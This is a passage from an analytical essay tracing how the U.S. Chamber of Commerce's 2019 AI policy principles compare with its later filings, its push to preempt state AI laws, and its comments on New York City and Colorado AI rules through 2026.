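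C_TEC named the principles in two filings of September 2021. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Letter to NIST on Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias* (2021) cites them to argue that low-stakes systems need less scrutiny for bias. Some tests for bias require data on legally protected characteristics, such as race, and C_TEC conceded in the letter that much of this data is unavailable or that companies do not store it. Without this data, outsiders can rarely prove the empirical link to discrimination that the Chamber wanted agencies to look for.

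Five days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) commented on NIST's plan for a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and cited the Principles three times. C_TEC recommended a "risk triage" that sorts uses of AI into low and high risk, although Bradley had called such a division "overly simplistic" less than a year earlier. C_TEC may have meant the triage only as a first step, but the change suggests that the Chamber still had no settled way to measure risk. C_TEC also wrote that low-risk applications should get "a light regulatory touch". The Principles never use the similar term "light-touch", though it fits them.

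In the same filing, C_TEC acknowledged that companies cannot identify or measure every risk of AI. It wanted NIST to recommend reasonable precautions for such cases, provided they did not limit innovation. This goes further than the 2019 principles on harms that are hard to prove, although the precautions would be voluntary. C_TEC later commented on both drafts of the framework, in May and September 2022.

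On 17 October 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) answered questions from the International Trade Administration, the federal agency that promotes American exports, about selling AI abroad. It again listed the ten principles, with none added, dropped or renamed since 2019. It had by then developed the principle on cross-border data into a request for a digital trade agreement among several countries that would guarantee data flows and forbid forced localisation.

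The Chamber used the filing to criticise both the EU and the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published two weeks earlier. It complained that stakeholders had not driven the drafting of the Blueprint, and warned that other governments could cite the document to justify restrictions on American companies.

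## How the Chamber's later positions compare with the 2019 text

Five months after it criticised the White House's Blueprint, the Chamber released a report that seemed to ask for more regulation of AI. The report came from the Commission on AI Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation, which the Chamber had set up in 2022. Two former members of Congress, Democrat John Delaney and Republican Mike Ferguson, chaired the commission. It held five hearings in the United States and London and asked for written evidence three times. It heard 87 witnesses, according to Quaadman (2023), a C_TEC executive who sent the report to a Senate subcommittee that May.

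### A call for regulation?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Commission 2023* (2023), includes the sentence "A failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". Smalley (2023) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls for AI regulation*, that the call for regulation departed from the Chamber's "typical anti-regulatory stance".

The commission's actual advice departed less from the 2019 text. It had five pillars. *Efficiency* means enforcing existing laws and filling their gaps, *proportionality* means taking a risk-based approach to those gaps, and *flexibility* means using non-binding "soft law" that companies, experts, civil society and government write together. These three ideas are all in the Principles. *Neutrality* means regulating uses and outcomes rather than the technology itself, and the Chamber had already asked OMB to do this in 2020.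 *Collegiality* means that federal agencies should share their expertise and coordinate.

Reuters was right about the tone, though. In 2019 the Chamber wanted governments to weigh any regulation against the benefits that would be lost, whereas the commission considered the absence of regulation harmful. The commission also accepted new laws to protect citizens' rights and foster public trust. Those grounds are looser than concrete harm with an empirical link to AI. It is hard to tell how much looser they are, because the report was "short on specifics", as The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be 'top priority' for Congress* put it.

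The Chamber's press release, *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023), softened the sentence about failure to regulate AI by adding "smartly", so that it refers to a "failure to smartly regulate AI". Under this wording, a badly designed law counts as a failure just as much as no law.

The most obvious addition was national security, which the Principles did not cover. The commission wanted heavy investment in testing military AI, faster procurement, and adherence to existing international norms for AI-enabled weapons.

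The Chamber described the commission's mandate as "independent, bipartisan". A commissioner from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, repeated the description in the institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*. The commission was bipartisan, but its independence was limited. Quaadman told the Senate that "we commissioned" it, and C_TEC used the report in its own lobbying. The members may have reached their conclusions freely, but their agreement with the Principles is weak evidence that outsiders shared the Chamber's views.

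### From patchwork to preemption

None of the five pillars concerns state law. The Chamber supported preemption in its 2020 letter to OMB. In November 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and local chambers still told state leaders it was vital that "governments at all levels" set policies to encourage AI. By mid-2025, the Chamber was asking Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws altogether.

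The House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to a budget bill in May 2025. Richards (2025), then C_TEC's policy director, endorsed it on 6 June. Three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent Senate leaders a letter of support with more than 100 state and local business groups and five other national associations. The five represent career colleges, oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment. None is a technology group, in contrast to the leadership of the 2019 AI Working Group.

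These signatories suited the letter's argument, which was mostly about small businesses. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers over millions of customers, but a small one that sells in several states may have to give up a useful tool. The letter cited a 2024 Chamber survey in which 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of "legal or compliance issues". A majority also feared that other states' laws would raise their costs. The signatories added that companies build one national product to satisfy the strictest states, so people elsewhere lose out too.

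The mechanism is plausible, but the 25% does not measure the effect of state AI laws. Owners may have had copyright, privacy or federal rules in mind, and Colorado's broad AI law had not yet taken effect. The letter's other main figure, more than 1,000 state and local bills in 2025, counts proposals. Only four states had enacted a general AI framework by August, according to a count cited in a study of Colorado's law by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group critical of the law.

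Forty attorneys general, including those of Tennessee and Utah as well as California and New York, had already written to Congress against the moratorium. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025), they argued that states had developed their laws with input from consumers and industry, and would need to respond to new, unforeseeable dangers. They also argued that the moratorium would remove the states' protections without a federal replacement, leaving AI "entirely unregulated at any level".

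Bradley (2025), by then calling the moratorium a "national learning period", replied to such critics on 30 June. He argued that federal regulators would keep their powers and that state attorneys general could still enforce laws that applied to all technologies. Bradley had the stronger argument on this point. Ten days later Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest, reached under general laws of that kind. But such laws mostly let a state act after someone has been harmed. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific duties that might prevent harm, such as an annual assessment of a lending model.

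The attorneys general had a stronger point about the missing federal law. The Chamber had offered Congress a national privacy statute to replace the state ones, but on AI it now wanted the states to stop first and Congress to legislate later. Richards and Bradley both cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against exploitative deepfake images, as proof that Congress could act. But according to the Common Sense Institute's study, the previous Congress passed none of the over 150 AI bills its members introduced. A moratorium might even have made a federal AI law less likely, since California's privacy law had given companies a reason to want a national one.

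The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. House Republicans then tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). In November 2025, while Congress was considering a renewed ban, 36 attorneys general urged it to work with the states instead, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025).

In December, President Trump issued an executive order against the patchwork of state AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent. The request made sense because a later president can revoke an executive order, and an order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The order led to a legislative framework, published on 20 March 2026, in which the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States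 could still enforce laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded the framework the same day. In a statement that Law360 quoted, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, accused the White House of trying to kill state laws without setting "even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the document was hollow apart from preemption, which he called the top priority of large technology companies.

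The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is just as firm in *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026), C_TEC's agenda for the year, which states that Congress "must pass legislation that prevents states from doing Congress's job". In 2019 the Chamber had asked only that governments "should avoid creating a patchwork". It wanted uniform rules both times, but only the 2019 wording left states free to coordinate among themselves.

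By late 2026, Congress had not agreed to the single standard the Chamber wants. In June, a Republican and a Democrat published a draft federal framework for comment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Congress was considering a federal "floor" by the end of November. A floor normally means minimum rules that states may exceed, so companies would still not have a single standard.

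### Where the $50 billion comes from

In the 2026 priorities, the Chamber wrote that "sweeping" laws in states like Colorado and California could cost the economy more than $50 billion in GDP and a quarter of a million jobs. It cited no source. The GDP figure matches an estimate that Crenshaw and Richards (2025) published for C_TEC in November, but the jobs figure does not.

Their estimate starts from the Common Sense Institute's study of Colorado's 2024 law, which would have made companies manage the risk of discrimination in high-risk AI systems. The calculation ran as follows:

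1. The institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries: finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services.
2. It put this into an economic model from the firm REMI. In 2030 Colorado would have roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and over $4 billion less GDP.
3. The Chamber used a REMI model to extend Colorado's requirements to the whole country. With a 1% fall in productivity, the loss by 2030 came to $53.7 billion in GDP and up to 713,000 jobs.
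4. In another scenario, small businesses' investment in AI slowed by 0.17%, and the country lost 92,000 jobs.

Neither scenario produces a quarter of a million. That number may come from a different run of the model, but its origin is unclear.

The institute's $53.7 billion estimate has a weak basis. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the institute "projects" a 1% decline in productivity, but the institute's key findings present the 1% as an assumed rise in costs, chosen to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could matter. The institute also says it generally leaves out effects on consumers, so it would not count benefits such as fewer wrongful loan refusals. The estimate therefore covers only one side of the comparison that governments should make under the Principles. Even if accurate, $53.7 billion is less than 0.2% of an economy of about $30 trillion.

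Another problem with using the figure to argue for preemption is that the Chamber modelled one set of requirements applied in every state, not a patchwork of different state laws. A federal law with the same content as Colorado's would presumably cost the same. Crenshaw and Richards's partial answer is that companies operating nationwide are in effect bound by the strictest state. But that makes the estimate an argument against strict rules at either the state or federal level.

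### The other clauses

The Chamber changed most of the remaining principles less, as a comparison with the commission's report and the 2026 priorities shows.

| 2019 principle | Later position | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary governance | Soft law (2023); voluntary standards and existing law first (2026) | Very little |
| Research and development | Continued support for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data (2026) | Same aim, with a named programme |
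| Workforce | Retraining and "targeted refinements" to H-1B visas for skilled workers (2023); nothing on immigration (2026) | More specific, then less |
| Government data | Digitise government and open data for research (2026) | Very little |
| Privacy | A national law modelled on Virginia's, with "strong preemption" and no private lawsuits (2026) | The 2019 text only referred to such demands |
| Intellectual property | More resources for the patent office (2023); no policies that threaten property rights (2026) | Wider, since the 2019 text did not mention patents |
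| Cross-border data | Nothing in the 2026 priorities | Probably no change, since GRC handles most trade policy |

The 2026 priorities also cover some new subjects. The Chamber promised to defend data centres, while accepting that concerns about their energy use and environmental effects need to be addressed. It asked policymakers to recognise the value of open-source AI, and warned agencies not to apply national security laws to unrelated domestic issues.

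The Chamber still wanted a risk-based approach where existing law has gaps, and cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as its example. That law easily meets the 2019 test because exploitative deepfakes are a specific use of AI with an identifiable victim. The example gives little guidance on lending or hiring systems, where harm is much harder to prove.

### New York City and Colorado

While lobbying for preemption, the Chamber also responded to proposed state and local rules. Tomkowitz (2026) commented for C_TEC on a package of bills before the New York City Council in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testimony posted on 26 October 2026. One bill would require third-party validation before anyone could market, sell or deploy an AI system. Tomkowitz objected that this amounted to a pre-deployment approval system and could cover low-risk software.

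The objection about low-risk software follows directly from the Principles. Hiring an outside validator for every spam filter would waste money. But Tomkowitz also wanted to replace mandatory approval with assessment and documentation for high-risk uses. That proposal is consistent with the Chamber's 2023 opposition to compulsory audits, and it has the same weakness, since a company with a dangerous product would be judging its own work.

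Tomkowitz also opposed letting individuals sue and paying bounties to whistleblowers, arguing that both could encourage speculative litigation without making anyone safer. He did support protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith, and he backed efforts to make AI incidents more transparent, provided companies had time to verify the facts. The Principles contain neither of these two ideas. Both could help produce the evidence of harm that the Chamber has wanted since 2019, because employees often learn of a failure first and incident reports let outsiders see patterns.

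Tomkowitz's testimony suggested that the city's bills might be unnecessary because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. This was a reversal, because a year earlier Crenshaw and Richards had complained that a New York bill, very probably the one that became the RAISE Act, aimed "to hamper AI investment".

In Colorado, the Chamber commented on draft rules for the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act of 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), sent in July, asked for separate guidance for fields such as finance and healthcare, broadly in line with the Principles. The state took formal comments from 11 August to 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, 2026), and Crenshaw's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (2026) raised detailed objections on 10 September.

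If the bank whose model penalises frequent changes of address turned down someone in Colorado, the draft rules would require it to tell the applicant the principal reason, the score it gave them and the name of each source of its data. Crenshaw wanted the first notice limited to a plain-language description, with sources identified only by category, such as "public records". He argued that naming sources would expose trade secrets and supplier relationships, and that many companies do not know all the original sources of their data.

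The last point is a practical difficulty, but it is also a reason for concern, because a company that does not know where its data came from can hardly check it. Naming the source matters most when the data is wrong. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's addresses needs to know which company to contact, and the label "public records" does not help much.

Crenshaw also objected to a provision that a company would violate if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision. He thought this would effectively ban any system too opaque for its individual results to be explained. The Chamber had endorsed explainability in 2019 and 2020, but it thought this state proposal to enforce something similar went too far.

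The Chamber also repeated its demand for an empirical link. One option in the draft would apply the law whenever a system's output had more than a trivial effect on a decision. Crenshaw preferred to require that the output be a "substantial factor", because a human might reach the same conclusion independently. The concern is fair, but a loan officer who approves almost everything the model recommends may not be exercising much judgement.

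For interoperability, Crenshaw asked Colorado to presume that companies comply if they follow certain other frameworks. These included NIST's voluntary framework, which would gain some legal force as a result, and California's regulations on automated decisions. He and Richards had attacked those regulations in November 2025 as "extensive red tape". The Chamber evidently preferred that companies follow one rule it disliked rather than two different ones.

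The bank might avoid most of these duties, because Crenshaw asked the state to exclude credit underwriting tools already covered by federal laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2019 this request would have simply applied the principle on existing law. But the federal effects test ended in July 2026, seven weeks before Crenshaw filed his comments. The exclusion would therefore leave lending models to a federal law that had just become weaker on unintended discrimination.
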